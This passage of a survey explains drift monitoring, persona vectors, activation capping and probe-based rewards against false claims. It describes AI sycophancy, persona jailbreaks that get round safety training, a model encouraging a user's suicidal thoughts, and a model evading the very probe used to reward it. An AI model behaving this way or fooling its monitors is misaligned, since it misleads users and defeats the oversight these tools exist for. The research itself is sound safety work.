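Accuracy fell by less than one point in each group under weak drift and by about four points under strong drift. Most of the harm therefore came from a change in the kind of error, which overall accuracy barely reflects. False positives rose in each group, but by more percentage points in the protected group. Age was not among the top five features before or after the change, so an auditor who looked only at those five would have had no warning.

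The method failed to detect the change partly because Zafar and colleagues compared only the leading features and their order, a summary about as crude as Amazon's. A classifier trained on the full set of attributions might have detected it, but they didn't try one. Even that classifier could not have shown that the errors fell more heavily on one group, which requires collecting outcomes and counting the errors in each group.

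Zafar and colleagues propose combining four signals: the feature attributions, a multivariate test on the inputs, an estimate of accuracy from the model's own confidence, and a small decision tree that imitates the model. A change in any one of them would call for an audit. The combination raised an alert in all 22 cases, including the one where AUC went from 87.00 to 86.99. They didn't test it on unchanged data, so its false alarm rate is unknown, though they acknowledge it may be too high. The decision tree may be oversensitive, because refitting a tree to new records can change its leading features even when the records come from the same source.

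### When explanations get old

Drift may also invalidate explanations that people have already received or filed. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) tested whether explanations remain faithful as the data change, and whether an old model's explanations still apply to its replacement.

He used a public dataset of card transactions in time order. He trained the model on the first 60% and split the rest into four windows of 59,054 transactions each. The model was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats a transaction as suspicious if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the others. He scored each feature's contribution with an attribution method designed for such models.

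To test an explanation, Ozechi replaced the five features it ranked highest with their typical values from the training data and measured how much the suspicion score changed. If those features drove the decision, the score should change more than it does after replacing random features. It changed about 12 to 24 times as much, depending on how many features he replaced.

For the original model, replacing the top five features changed the score by 3.49% in the first window and 3.17% in the last, a relative fall of 9.1%. Ozechi interprets this as a loss of faithfulness, but the small decline may instead reflect decisions that depend slightly more on features outside the top five. He calculated a fresh explanation for every transaction, and the top five features' share of the attributions fell from about 18% to 17%. When a decision depends more on other features, replacing the top five changes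 the score less, even if the explanation is perfectly accurate.

Comparing the old and new models is more useful. Ozechi retrained the model on the data up to each window, then replaced the features that the original model's explanations had ranked highest. This changed the new model's score 72 to 77% as much as replacing the features that its own explanations ranked highest. The old explanations therefore missed about a quarter of the measured effect from the first window, and this gap did not grow over the four windows. They were still far better than random explanations.

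The study covers one dataset, one kind of model and one attribution method, so these percentages may not apply elsewhere. It also depends on the claim that the data had no concept drift. One test for drift measured whether knowing the fraud labels made it easier to tell old transactions from new ones. Only 3 to 4% of the transactions were fraudulent, so the labels could hardly have helped much, and the test may have missed a real change.

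An organisation should generate each explanation with the model that made the decision and keep it with that decision. If a lender updates its model after refusing a loan, the applicant's notice remains correct because the old model made the refusal, but it becomes less useful for working out how to get the next application approved.

### Estimating the error itself

A team can check whether a model has become less accurate by using methods that focus on its error. In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody knows when a change in attributions reliably indicates a loss of accuracy. They propose explanatory performance estimation, which estimates the loss without new labels and divides it among the features that changed.

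The method first matches recent records with old ones so that the total distance between matched records is as small as possible. The older record's known outcome can then stand in for the recent record's missing one. Finally, the method switches features between the matched records and rescores the results to calculate how much each feature's change added to the expected error.

Suppose a form starts collecting monthly income instead of annual income. The method matches an applicant listed with an income of €3,000 and debts of €10,000 to an earlier applicant who had an income of €36,000 and debts of €9,000, and who repaid. The model predicted a 10% risk of default for the earlier applicant. Replacing only that applicant's income with the new applicant's raises the prediction to 60%, replacing only the debt raises it to 12%, and replacing both raises it to 64%. Since the earlier applicant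 repaid, all 54 points of the increase count as added error. The Shapley values average each feature's effect over the two orders of replacement, which assigns 51 points to income and 3 to debt.

The lender now knows where to look and can correct the form instead of paying to retrain the model. Decker and colleagues make the same point about a faulty sensor or a speckled camera lens, which retraining would not repair. In their experiments on images, audio and tables, the method identified harmful changes better than several alternatives.

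The estimate is accurate only if the method matches new records to comparable old ones. If the new applicants really are poorer, and not just filling in a different form, the method may use outcomes from people unlike them. It also can't detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because each new record then matches an old one with the same values and the estimated loss is zero. Decker and colleagues note that estimating performance without labels is impossible if the data can change in arbitrary ways, so every such method has to assume something about the change.

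TRIPODD, a test described by Panda, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Model Drift Detection*, avoids this problem by using labels. It compares a window of old records with a window of recent ones and measures how much each feature helps the model in each. For feature k and a set S of other features, it calculates

[R_old(S) − R_old(S ∪ {k})] − [R_new(S) − R_new(S ∪ {k})]

R(S) is the model's average error with only the features in S as input and the rest set to zero. Suppose adding the income feature to a set containing only debt reduces the error rate from 30% to 20% in the old window, but only from 30% to 27% in the new one. The reduction from adding income has therefore shrunk by 7 points, from 10 to 3.

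For each feature, TRIPODD takes the largest such difference over the sets it tries. To estimate how large a difference could arise by chance, it mixes the old and new records, draws pairs of windows from the mixture and repeats the calculation. It then reports every feature whose difference is too large to be chance. In tests on ten synthetic and five real datasets, TRIPODD detected drift about as well as established methods that track errors but don't identify the features involved.

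TRIPODD compares predictions with outcomes, so it can detect concept drift that every label-free method misses. It can also raise an alarm when the overall error hasn't changed, if one feature has become more useful and another less. A team should therefore check the overall error before retraining.

| Method | Needs recent labels? | Can it detect concept drift when the inputs stay the same? | What it gives the team |
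|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on inputs | No | No | Inputs that changed |
| Amazon's ranking score | No | No | One score for the whole ranking |
| Explanation shift | No | No | Features the model now uses differently |
| Explanatory performance estimation | No | No | Estimated loss of accuracy for each feature |
| TRIPODD | Yes | Yes | Features whose effect on the error changed |
| Direct error tracking | Yes | Yes | The error rate, overall or by group |

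Attribution alarms make most sense as a low-effort supplement to tests on inputs and predictions, mainly to help a team decide which features to investigate first. A steady attribution score is poor evidence that a model still works. If the team can get some labels early, even a small random sample is more informative. For example, if a model is normally wrong in 5% of cases and staff check 400 random decisions a week, they will usually find between 11 and 29 errors. If the error rate doubles, they will find about 40 and notice within a week or two. Lenders can't do this because they can't check today whether a borrower will default in two years. That delay gives them an especially strong reason to use indirect alarms, but it also makes it hard to find out whether the alarms are right.

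## Tracking and preventing personality changes with persona vectors

A language model's behaviour can drift, and so can its inputs. To track a change such as growing flattery, a team needs a way to measure the trait. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed using persona vectors, which are directions in the model's activations that correspond to character traits. Developers can also use these vectors during training to keep the model from learning a trait.

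### From contrasting answers to a score

To make a vector for flattery, researchers have the model answer the same questions under two kinds of instruction, one that asks for flattery and one that asks for the opposite. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction for each trait. A second model graded every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only answers that passed on both. They averaged the activations at one layer over the tokens of these answers and calculated

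v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

The trait score of a new answer is the projection of its average activation h onto this direction:

s = h·v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v.

Suppose a model has only two activations. Its flattering answers average (4, 5) and its plain answers average (1, 1). The difference between them, v, is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. The plain average scores (1×3 + 1×4)/5 = 1.4, and the flattering average scores 6.4. A new answer with activations (2, 3) scores 3.6, slightly less than halfway from the plain score to the flattering one.

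An answer with activations (5, −2) is 5 units away from the plain average but has the same score, 1.4, because the difference between them is at right angles to the flattery direction. That difference might come from a change of subject, and a flattery monitor should ignore it.

Steering uses the same direction. Adding 2 units of it to (2, 3) gives (3.2, 4.6), which raises the score from 3.6 to 5.6 and should make the answer more flattering.

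The vector captures every difference between the two sets of answers. If the flattering answers were also more enthusiastic, the vector will partly measure enthusiasm, and an enthusiastic but honest answer will score too high for flattery.

### Better at reading than at steering

Subtracting averages works well for detecting a concept but poorly for making a model express it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on 500 concepts in two small Gemma 2 models. It measured detection by AUC. For steering, a language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these grades, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

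| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, best method | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, a small add-on | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder component | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Researchers compute a persona vector as a difference of averages. This method was among the best at detecting concepts, but it steered models far worse than a written instruction did, and the gap was even wider on the larger of the two models. The linear probe detected concepts just as well but steered even worse.

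These results support using persona vectors to monitor a model or screen its training data, but they count against steering a deployed model with a vector when the developer could write an instruction instead. The evidence about character traits is only indirect, because the concepts tested were mostly topics and particular kinds of word, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Wu and colleagues also tested whether a method could add a concept, whereas developers usually want to suppress a trait.

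Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they used supervision to select and label the autoencoders' components, steering came close to the LoRA result. But prompting, the simplest baseline, scored 0.894 against LoRA's 0.615, so autoencoders would still be well behind prompting even if they matched LoRA.

Developers can also combine the two approaches. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) searched for short prompts that move a model's activations away from a persona direction. They report a sycophancy rate of 49.9% with these prompts, compared with 79.2%, and better results than with handwritten prompts or direct steering. The most effective prompts were often fragments in several languages that made little sense. If the test offers two answers per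 question, a model merely confused by such a prompt would also score about 50%.

### Drift in long conversations

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses a single direction in a model's activations to measure how far the model has moved from the helpful Assistant its developers trained it to play. The researchers had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles such as consultant, bard and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over all the roles. Consultants and reviewers lie towards the Assistant end, and ghosts and bards towards the other.

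The researchers then had other language models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The score stayed in the Assistant's normal range when the model helped with coding and writing. In all three models, it fell much lower when the user talked through emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature.

A model's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just written, though earlier turns also have some influence, so the movement is only partly the slow build-up that "drift" suggests. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next answer landed, but only about 10% of the change from the previous answer. A monitor should score every turn, since a practical question may immediately return the model to its usual persona.

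To test whether a low score predicts harm, Lu and colleagues assigned the model a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The correlation between the first-turn score and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude, so the score accounted for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Farther from that end, the rate depended heavily on the role. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A low score is therefore a reason to look at a conversation, and a vector for a specific trait such as malice might then help distinguish between roles like these.

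Lu and colleagues also used the axis to limit drift. Their method, activation capping, sets a floor τ for the score and changes the activations only when the score falls below it:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v has a length of 1. If the floor is 3 and an answer scores 1.4, capping adds 1.6 units of the Assistant direction. If the answer scores 5, capping adds nothing. Ordinary steering would push both answers by the same amount.

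The researchers tested capping on Qwen and Llama with jailbreak prompts, which here assigned the model a harmful persona to try to get around its safety training. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. It also mitigated the drift in a simulated conversation where Llama had encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts.

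The 60% figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and floors and used these same tests to choose the best one. Many jailbreaks would also still succeed after a 60% cut. They worked 65 to 89% of the time on the unmodified models, and one that worked 80% of the time would still work 32% of the time. The best floor was close to the Assistant's average score, so capping probably also slightly changes many ordinary answers.

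AxBench doesn't show whether prompting would work better here. A developer's instruction has to compete with the user's prompt, which causes the problem, whereas a floor on the activations applies whatever the user writes. But Lu and colleagues mainly compared their method with the unmodified models, so we don't know how much of the 60% a good instruction would have achieved.

### Screening training data

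Further training can change a model's character for every user, not just within one conversation. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Moskvoretskii and colleagues credit Chen and colleagues with showing that developers can use persona vectors to monitor fine-tuning and filter unsafe training data.

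A developer can monitor personality changes by asking the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning and comparing the average trait scores. If the flattery score rises from 2 to 4.5 on questions unrelated to the training material, something in that material has probably changed the model's character.

Screening happens before the model has learned anything. The developer runs the model over each proposed training answer, records the activations and projects them onto the vector. A high score alone is a poor reason to remove an example, because some requests call for warmth. It is more informative to compare the training answer with the one the model would have given anyway. Suppose the flattery scores are as follows:

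| Request | Training answer | Model's own answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a mediocre poem | 6.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Write a wedding toast | 5.8 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Explain a tax rule | 1.5 | 1.6 | −0.1 |

The poem is the example to worry about. The toast is nearly as flattering, but the model already writes toasts that way, so it would learn little from this one.

Small differences can matter when there are many of them. If 100,000 answers are each only 0.3 more flattering than the model's own, no single example stands out, yet together they all push training in the same direction. A developer should therefore also look at the average difference across the dataset. (Influence functions, by contrast, don't need a named trait.)

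Screening finds only traits for which the developer has made a vector. Removing flagged examples can also discard useful training data. For example, medical conversations may contain sound advice from doctors who flatter their patients, and the developer would like the model to learn the advice but not the flattery.

### Adding a trait so that the model doesn't learn it

Preventative steering can keep fine-tuning from making a model more prone to flattery. The developer adds the flattery vector to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the model towards flattery, training doesn't have to change the weights to produce it.

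Training adjusts the weights to make the model's answers more like the training answers. Suppose the model's answers have a flattery score of 2 and the doctors' answers score 6. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to add the missing 4 points. If the developer's vector already adds them, the flattery in the data produces no error, so training doesn't change the weights to increase flattery. The medical advice still produces errors, so the model learns it as usual. When the developer removes the vector, the score falls back to 2.

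| Method | Vector added in training | Change in the weights | Vector subtracted in use | Flattery score in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0 | +4 | 0 | 6 |
| Steering afterwards | 0 | +4 | 4 | 2 |
| Preventative steering | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Preventative steering, too weak | 3 | +1 | 0 | 3 |
| Preventative steering, too strong | 5 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Real training is messier because the training targets are words rather than activations, and a vector that is the right strength for one answer may be too strong for the next.

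In this example, steering afterwards reduces the trait just as much. But the weights still contain the flattery, so the developer has to subtract the vector whenever the model answers, whereas a model trained with preventative steering runs without any intervention. Subtracting the vector also moves an answer that would have scored 1.4 to −2.6, a value that may never have occurred in training, and this can harm the model's abilities. In AxBench, stronger steering made every method worse at following the user's instructions. Saini and colleagues found that injecting a vector shifted activations away from their usual distribution, while prompts did not.

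Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, object that earlier checks measured only capability. They applied vectors for sycophancy and hallucination to three models and added three safety benchmarks. Preventative steering changed which requests the models refused, and the size of the change depended on the trait. A developer who checks only MMLU could therefore reduce a model's sycophancy without noticing that it now refuses different requests.

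An impure vector could explain this. Suppose the sycophancy direction also contains some willingness to comply with any request. Adding it during training makes the model too compliant, so training adjusts the weights toward refusal to match the data. When the developer removes the vector, the extra refusals remain. A different mixture would produce the opposite error, which would fit the finding that the effect varies by trait.

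AxBench provides little evidence about preventative steering, because the vector doesn't have to produce good answers once the model is in use. The relevant baselines are deleting the flagged examples, or asking for flattery in the prompt during training and dropping that request afterwards.

Steering during training can also have the opposite effect and teach a trait. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, used it in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem under different amounts of steering, for example −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Each answer then earns

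reward = r₀ + αβ

where r₀ is the reward for solving the problem, β is the amount of steering and α sets how much the trait counts. If a correct answer is worth 1 and α is 1, a correct answer with steering of 0.3 earns 1.3, a correct one with −0.3 earns 0.7, and a wrong one with 0.3 earns only 0.3.

The crucial difference is whether the vector is present during the weight update. Zhang and colleagues train the model without the vector to reproduce the best answers it wrote with the vector, so the weights have to learn the vector's effect. In preventative steering, the vector supplies that effect during the update, so the weights don't have to learn it.

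On mathematics and general knowledge questions, the method controlled traits such as verbosity and expressed confidence better than simply rewarding the trait, while accuracy stayed the same or improved. It helps most when the model rarely shows the trait on its own, because an ordinary reward then has little to reinforce. But the bonus depends on how much steering the researchers applied, not on what the answer says, so if the vector matches the trait poorly, training will reinforce whatever behavior the vector does produce.

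### When a vector persists and when extraction fails

Each of these uses requires a vector, and a team that trains a model in several stages would like to know whether it needs a new one for each stage. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may have existed even earlier, but the model couldn't yet write the coherent answers needed to extract them.

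The traits developed at different speeds. The vector for evil reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour still barely worked at the end of pretraining. Vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished chat model after three further stages of training. Of these stages, preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, weakened evil and sycophancy the most. A second open model, Apertus 8B, gave similar results.

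The directions did change, however. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, or an angle of roughly 73 degrees. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be almost exactly at right angles, so 0.3 is a real but loose resemblance. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested transfer by steering, which needs only a roughly correct direction. Monitoring needs a more precise one, because it has to distinguish a small rise in flattery from ordinary variation. A team should therefore recompute its vectors for each version it monitors.

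Extracting a persona vector is harder when a model refuses to show the trait. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits on Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if the model already showed it strongly and steering added little, steerable if steering clearly increased it from a lower level, and intractable if neither was true or the standard procedure failed.

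| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 5, plus evil |

When the instructions contained the word "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to write any examples. Its safety training thus blocked the standard way of measuring the trait, which needs those examples to subtract from. Zeng and colleagues instead extracted the vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model and added it to the original. The original then showed the trait, although some refusals remained in its written reasoning. A vector may therefore work in a model even if researchers can't extract it from that model.

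Steering had its largest effects on hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy, which models mostly don't show by default and which are the most important for a drift monitor to catch. The evidence is weaker for good traits that a model might lose. Both models naturally showed all nine traits related to working as an agent, including ethical behaviour. Zeng and colleagues only steered towards each trait, so their experiment doesn't show whether a vector would detect a decline in one.

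They also steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Some pairs of steerable traits interfered with each other, making both much weaker. Developers who want to prevent several traits in one training run should test the vectors together, because vectors that work well separately may not work well together.

### Goodfire's assessment inside OpenAI

At least one leading company now has outside interpretability researchers monitoring its training runs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that will assess its models from inside the company. Only Goodfire's part concerns interpretability tools.

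Goodfire says it will use its platform to "monitor training runs, debug undesired behavior, and improve alignment", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Its researchers will work at OpenAI and analyse the models' internals. A Chinese summary of Goodfire's announcement, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, describes the focus as "model forensics", which involves looking for known risks and for training anomalies that ordinary monitoring might miss. Persona vectors would suit the search for known risks, but these descriptions don't show whether Goodfire uses them.

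According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Goodfire will also publish what it learns. So far, the two organisations appear to have published only their plans. There are no public figures on how many problems Goodfire has found, how often its alarms were false or whether OpenAI changed a training run because of them.

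Critics doubt that this counts as an independent assessment. Mother Jones called the details of Goodfire's role the vaguest of the four, and the blogger thezvi thought it looked a lot like contract work, though he welcomed the extra help with interpretability. The Information had reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A close relationship probably helps with debugging, since Goodfire needs OpenAI's researchers to act on what it finds, but it is a drawback if the public is supposed to rely on the results.

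An earlier Goodfire project better shows what such work can achieve. In September 2026, Ai2, which develops the OLMo models, described how Goodfire had studied the preference data for OLMo 3. Goodfire's method predicts which behaviours the data will strengthen before full training. Preference training had improved the model's general abilities but also made it more willing to answer harmful requests framed as fiction or hypothetical questions. Goodfire traced part of this change to individual examples in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one discouraged compliance, then tested targeted corrections.

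The method also detected a change that no one would have made a persona vector for. Training had made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish.

Ai2 publishes the training examples, the intermediate versions of the model and the training recipes, so other researchers can repeat Goodfire's experiments. OpenAI gives its assessors, but not the public, access to some similar materials, so outsiders will have much less to check Goodfire's findings against.

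## Rewarding a language model with probes on its own activations

Goodfire has also used probes to train a model to make fewer false claims. Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and code because a program can check each answer almost instantly. A long answer about a court case or a disease is harder to check, because a person or a language model with web access has to look up every claim. That is too slow and expensive for the millions of attempts that training requires. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) instead used probes on the model's own activations to score the attempts.

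This can work because a model's activations often contain signs that a claim is false, even when the model writes it. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the project, suggests possible reasons why the model still writes such claims. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers whether or not they were true. The model may also have little evidence that the user wants facts, since people ask it for fiction too.

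### From fact-checks to rewards

The researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 12B roughly 21,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history, and told it to give plenty of detail. Gemini 2.5 Pro then listed nearly 5 million checkable claims from about 77,000 answers and looked up each one twice on the web. It found 23% of the claims unsupported and could not determine whether another 12% were supported.

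Two probes were trained on these labels. One marks where each claim begins and ends. The other estimates the probability that the claim is false, and had an AUC of 0.94 on new examples. Like Google's probes for cyber misuse, both learn how much weight to give each token.

The researchers then showed Gemma the false claims from its own answers, told it that a grader had flagged them, and asked it to keep, correct or withdraw each one. Gemini graded about 660,000 of the replies. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69% of the withdrawals withdrew the right claim. The researchers trained two more probes to predict these grades, one for corrections and one for withdrawals.

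From this point, training no longer needs Gemini. The model in training answers questions, the first two probes flag every claim they consider at least 70% likely to be false, and the model writes 32 replies to each flag it trains on. An untrained copy of Gemma checks that the replies are readable and specific. If p is the probe's estimate that a reply succeeds, the rewards are:

| Reply | Reward |
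|---|---|
| Garbled or too long | −0.2 |
| Vague, or not the action it was meant to be | 0 |
| Correction | p, kept between 0.1 and 0.95 |
| Withdrawal | 0.65 × (p − λ), with p − λ kept between 0.1 and 0.95 |

Withdrawing a claim is easier than correcting it, so with equal rewards the model might learn to withdraw everything. The number λ counteracts this. If w is the share of withdrawals among the usable replies, each step changes λ to

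λ + 0.2 (w − 0.4)

When 60% of the replies are withdrawals, λ rises by 0.04, so a withdrawal with a p of 0.9 earns 0.56 instead of 0.59. The reward keeps dropping until withdrawals fall to 40% of replies.

Finally, training compares each reply's reward with the average reward for replies to the same claim. If there were only four replies, with rewards of 0.8, 0.56, 0 and −0.2, the average would be 0.29. The update would make the first two replies more likely and the last two less likely. The researchers repeated this for 360 steps, with about 33,000 replies in each.

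### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested the result on 999 new questions and report 58% fewer false claims. Untrained Gemma made about 64 claims per answer, 17.5 of them false. The number fell in stages:

| Stage | False claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma | 17.5 |
| After training, without probes | 15.8 |
| After training, with a reply inserted after each flagged claim | 9.6 |
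| The same, after allowing for what the replies put right or got wrong | 7.4 |

The largest drop comes from inserting the replies while the model is still writing. Once the text contains a correction, the model is less likely to build further claims on the error, and it seems to become more careful in general. It also makes about 7% fewer claims, but that is far too few to explain the drop.

In the last row, the false claim stays in the text, followed by a phrase such as "actually, let me check that" and a correction or withdrawal. With these replies, 3.1 false claims per answer were resolved, but 0.9 true ones were wrongly challenged, for a net gain of 2.2.

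Training alone therefore reduced false claims by only 10%. Even this was a side effect, since the rewards were for replies to flagged claims and not for first drafts. But 10% understates what training contributed, because it also made the replies better. These set-ups allow a fairer comparison:

| Set-up | Reduction in false claims |
|---|---|
| Trained model, no probes in use | 10% |
| Untrained model, probes in use, replies inserted | 31% |
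| Trained model, probes in use, replies kept separate | 31% |
| Trained model, probes in use, replies inserted | 57% |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 replies | 58% |

If training is counted first, it contributes 10 points and the probes add 47. If the probes are counted first, they contribute 31 points and training adds 26. The Shapley value averages the two orders, giving training about 18 of the 57 points and the use of probes at run time about 39. A company that used the trained model without running probes and inserting replies in every conversation would get only the 10 points.

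Most of the remaining errors are ones the probes miss. Of every 100 false claims that the trained model makes with the full system, the probes flag 56 and miss 44. The model corrects about 12 of the flagged claims, withdraws 20 and mishandles 24.

Some of the successes are modest. In one answer, the model wrote that the European Commission had blocked a merger between Siemens and Alstom in 2005, but the decision came in 2019. The model added that it wasn't aware of a blocked acquisition in 2005. This counted as a good withdrawal, although it didn't give the right date. In another answer, the model invented a businessman as a party to *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case. Its withdrawal suggested that the case itself didn't exist, and Gemini graded this as a failure.

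The trained model also almost never keeps a true claim that the probes have wrongly flagged, whereas untrained Gemma kept such claims 29 to 44% of the time. The rewards probably caused this change, since they give credit for correcting or withdrawing a claim but not for keeping one. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken reply near the start disrupted the rest of the answer. For example, the model discussed a court case, wrote that it did not know of the case, and then kept alternating between the two.

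Gemini also did the final fact-checking, using the same instructions that produced the training labels. If Gemini is wrong about something, the probes may learn its mistake and the evaluation won't reveal it. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand but don't give an error rate.

### Other abilities and cost

Training changed the scores on most of ten standard benchmarks by less than a point. The main exception was MMLU, which fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Prasad and colleagues call the results similar on every benchmark, but MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a two-point drop is probably not due to chance. Some of the other benchmarks may not be sensitive enough to detect a loss. Before this training, Gemma scored 23.3 on the mathematics benchmark MATH in their set-up, compared with the 83.8 that Google reports, so most of the model's ability was not being measured.

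Training does not seem to have made the answers worse. Without inserted replies, the model made as many claims as it did before training, so it had not simply become vaguer. Gemini rated the trained model's answers better than untrained Gemma's in 50.9% of comparisons.

Scoring with probes cost about $3,800 in computation over the first 300 steps. Having Gemini score the same 9.8 million replies would have cost about $344,000 in web searches alone, or 90 times as much. But the $3,800 excludes the cost of labelling the probes' training data. At the same price per search, checking the 5 million claims twice in batches of ten would cost about $35,000, and grading the 660,000 replies another $23,000. With labelling included, the probes are perhaps five or six times cheaper than Gemini for a single training run. They approach being 90 times cheaper only if a developer reuses them for many runs.

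Gemma itself can serve as a much cheaper judge. Prasad and colleagues had untrained Gemma write 256 replies to each flagged false claim, then chose one using either Gemma's own written grades or the probes. A single random reply resolved the error 17% of the time, compared with 22% for replies chosen by Gemma's grades and 34% for replies chosen by the probes. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's grades made the model produce more false claims. The probes evidently recovered information from Gemma's activations that was missing from its written grades.

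Ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled replies reduced false claims by 39% when the probes were in use and replies were inserted, compared with 31% for the untrained model and 57% after reinforcement learning. It didn't reduce false claims in first drafts. The researchers evaluated only one fine-tuned model, so the exact gap between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is uncertain, but it is large enough to suggest that the probe rewards added something beyond the labels.

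### Why detecting an error doesn't correct it

If a direction in a model's activations indicates a false claim, one could steer the model away from it instead of training the model. Roy, Misra and colleagues tested this in *Detection Without Correction* (2026) on seven open models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model 500 trivia questions and calculated the difference between its average activations for right and wrong answers. They then added or subtracted this direction just before the answer began, at several strengths. This corrected no wrong answers in any of the models.

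Roy and colleagues report that steering corrected no wrong answers, even when they repeated the test with random sampling, which should correct a few by luck. This makes the result suspicious, and a technical fault could explain it. They also steered at only one position and one layer at a time, so other kinds of steering might work.

Better evidence comes from a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), which trained a model with 500 million parameters to solve number puzzles. A probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted, with an AUC of 0.98, whether the answer would be correct. Steering along the probe's direction did no better than steering along a random one, but using the probe to choose among 16 attempts raised accuracy from 55% to 67%.

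One explanation is that the direction correlates with errors but doesn't cause them. For example, if a model often gets the birth years of obscure composers wrong, a probe could predict these errors by detecting that the name is rare. Making the name seem more familiar wouldn't give the model the correct year, and might only make it state a wrong year more confidently.

Even a direction that influences the answer may be unable to correct it. Steering adds the same vector for every question, and a single "truth" direction doesn't contain the specific fact each question needs, such as the year 1921 or the city of Lyon. Steering could help if the model already represents the right answer and something else suppresses it, but not if the model never learned the answer.

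Using a probe as a reward avoids this problem because the probe only has to distinguish good replies from bad ones. The model produces the candidate replies, and training adjusts its weights to make the better ones more likely. When the model lacks the fact, it can still be rewarded for withdrawing the claim, an outcome that steering towards a correct answer can't produce. The probe must still measure what training is meant to improve. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports that choosing a robot's actions by the components of a sparse autoencoder raised the internal score but did not make the robot more successful.

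Roy and colleagues also found that a simpler signal, the model's confidence, often detected errors better than their probes. They measured confidence by the probabilities each model assigned to the words of its own answer. Confidence had a higher AUC than the probes in all five models with at least 410 million parameters, but not in the two smaller models. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, confidence had an AUC of 0.75 and the probe had 0.67.

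A probe can flag a likely error before the model writes anything, so a system could look up the answer first. But this early signal was weak in all seven models, with an AUC of at most 0.66. Goodfire's probe reached 0.94, probably because it is applied after the model has written a claim and was trained on millions of labels instead of 500 questions. Prasad and colleagues compared their probes with Gemma's written grades but not with its word probabilities, which take almost no extra compute to obtain. We therefore don't know how much of the reward those probabilities could have supplied.

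### The same probe as reward and check

Once a probe supplies the reward, it may no longer be a reliable check on the result, because training favours whatever raises the score. The model can raise it by making fewer false claims or by making false claims that the probe doesn't recognise.

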